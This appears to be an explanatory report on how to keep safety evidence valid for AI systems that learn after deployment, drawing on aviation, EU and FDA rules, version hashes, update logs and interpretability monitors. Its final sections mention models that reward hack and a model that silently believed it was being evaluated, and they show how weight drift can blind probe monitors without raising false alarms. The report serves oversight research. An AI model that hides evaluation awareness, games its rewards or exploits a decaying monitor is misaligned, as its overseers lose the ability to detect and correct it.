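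Anthropic already has something similar to a renewable safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims and includes a section on which dates such reports cover. Part of the argument relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Such evidence weakens as models change, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations.

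*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register in which every piece of evidence has an expiry date, a record of the exact configuration tested, and a list of what the evidence depends on. A change then cancels only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, if a server blocks refunds above a certain amount whatever the language model outputs, a change to the model's memory cancels tests of how the model responds to angry customers but not tests of the block.

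This could save a lot of testing, but the dependencies will be hard to list correctly. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code led it to give dangerous advice, and few people would have listed programming exercises as something that medical advice depends on. A learning system's memory also changes constantly, so the register would need a rule for how much change invalidates a test. Srivastava describes the register as a proposal and has not tested whether it improves decisions.

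Aviation has for years used a stricter rule for the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft software. The DO-330 standard specifies when such a tool needs a new qualification. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), a tool stays qualified if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyse which earlier evidence remains valid and then requalify the tool.

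By default, the qualification has lapsed, and the applicant has to prove otherwise. A change matters only if it affects the purpose for which people rely on the tool, regardless of how big it looks. Under this rule, the provider of a learning assistant would have to show that last month's learning had not affected the safety claim. But aviation's certification methods assume that software always gives the same output for the same input. Zietsman therefore proposes similar expiry rules for the documents that govern an AI system, such as its hidden instructions, but not for the system itself. Each document would state its maximum period of validity, the events that would end it sooner, and who must start the renewal.

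### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes rules for high-risk systems that learn, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

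Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. For example, a provider could document that it will retrain a system every month and that accuracy will stay between 90% and 95%. This accuracy range is similar to Barez's drift limit, except that the provider proposes it.

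*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be. If a provider could write only that the system "will improve with use", almost any learning would fall under the exception. Another problem with the definition is that a provider may not know that learning has affected compliance unless it retests its system.

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. Suppose a hiring system learns from the careers of people it recommended. It has no data on how well the rejected applicants would have done, so its early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

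None of these duties applies yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Many general-purpose assistants are not high-risk systems under the Act. Some of its rules for general-purpose models depend instead on the computing power used in training. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out that training compute becomes a less reliable guide to a model's abilities if the model gains abilities in use. Wilf-Townsend adds that there may eventually be at least as many different models as users.

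### Change control plans in the United States

The FDA has more experience with planned changes. It normally assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects a new submission when the device changes significantly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency introduced the idea of a predetermined change control plan for AI in 2019. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022.

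According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but the plan does not give the device general permission to learn on its own. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FDA's guidance on writing plans, most recently issued in August 2025, is not legally enforceable.

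Few manufacturers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorised plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of those plans, 83% described how the manufacturer would make and test changes, and 74% described how it would notify users.

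One of these plans has led to a published comparison of two versions of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, from CT scans. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

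| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version passed because the data ruled out a fall of 10 points or more, the margin set in the plan. The 3.6-point improvement is uncertain because it amounts to only three of the 83 patients with the disease. Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a manufacturer that updated its software every month would risk the overfitting that Sun and colleagues describe if it kept reusing those 300 patients.

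Fibresolve is an example of gated updating, with one planned change to a frozen system. It is good evidence that a regulator can authorise a change in advance and that a manufacturer can then test the changed version against the original. It provides no evidence about a device that learns from each patient.

### Identifiers, hashes, logs and memories

A version identifier should change whenever anything that affects behaviour changes. For a learning system, this includes the weights, hidden instructions, tools and stored memories. The provider could publish a hash of each part, which is a short code computed from the part's contents. If the contents change, the hash is practically certain to change too. An auditor could then check whether the system in use matches the tested one and, if not, see which part changed. If the pharmacy assistant's refusal rate fell and only the memory hash had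 changed, the observer could rule out new weights or instructions, which no outside test can do.

The hash has to cover all the weights that the provider runs. Liu and colleagues' method stores new knowledge in a separate file, so a model can keep learning while its released file stays the same. A hash of the released file would not reflect the update. The method's advantage is that the provider can remove the update and recover the original model exactly, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that earlier test results still apply to the updated model. An auditor also has to trust that the provider computed the hash from the system that customers use.

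Update logs should record when each update happened, which experience it used, and how the new version performed in tests. They must also include rejected versions, because an auditor who sees only the released ones cannot tell whether the provider undercounted the candidates it tested. Suppose a provider tests ten candidates for each of its first ten releases but counts each group of ten as one update when it calculates the error shares. If all 100 candidates are unsafe, the chance that at least one passes could be about 38%, not the 5% the provider claims.

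An auditor who can read an assistant's memories can search for dangerous notes and test the assistant with and without them. Reading alone isn't enough, because lessons that look harmless can still make an agent less safe, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in their experiments. Access to individual users' memories also creates a privacy problem. Wilf-Townsend raises this problem about monitoring individual copies in general. The provider could reduce it by running an auditor's tests on copies and disclosing only the results.

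All this assumes that the provider hosts the system. If assistants learn on their users' own computers, the provider may have no logs to disclose. Wilf-Townsend warns that control would then shift from AI companies to users, who are usually less able to test how their assistants have changed.

### Monitors of internal activity

Barez compares ordinary safety tests to a driving test for a car that later modifies its own engine. An alternative is to check that the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of testing thousands of prompts, and they might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. Barez acknowledges that the tools for tracking features through learning are not yet mature.

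Some internal monitors already work on particular models. The interpretability company Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in how their work is scored, and probes that detect it in real time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to translate another's internal activity into text. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, which an observer reading only its replies would have missed.

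Such tools are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its priorities over the year to December 2026, from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's team had made by late 2025. Anthropic now bases monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

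These monitors may also go out of date if the weights change. A simple probe measures how far the model's internal activity points in one fixed direction. Suppose unsafe cases score 3 standard deviations above normal ones on average, and the alarm is set at 2. The probe then catches 84% of unsafe cases. If learning rotates the signal by an angle θ, the average score shrinks to 3 × cos θ. A rotation of 20 degrees would reduce the share caught to 79%, and one of 60 degrees would reduce it to 31%. The rate of false alarms would stay the same, so it would not alert the provider to the decline.

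The evidence on how much this happens is indirect and mixed. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, harmful fine-tuning works through patterns of internal activity that the model already had, so a monitor built for those patterns before the fine-tuning might still work afterwards. But the translators that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained start as copies of the model they read. When that model is trained further, the translator does not change with it and may misread activity whose meaning has changed.

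A provider can check for this by testing the monitor with each update, for example by replaying 20 known unsafe cases through the new version. A probe that still worked would catch about 17 of them, while one whose signal had rotated by 60 degrees would catch about six. The check takes little work, but it covers only kinds of failure known to the provider, and the new version may fail in new ways.
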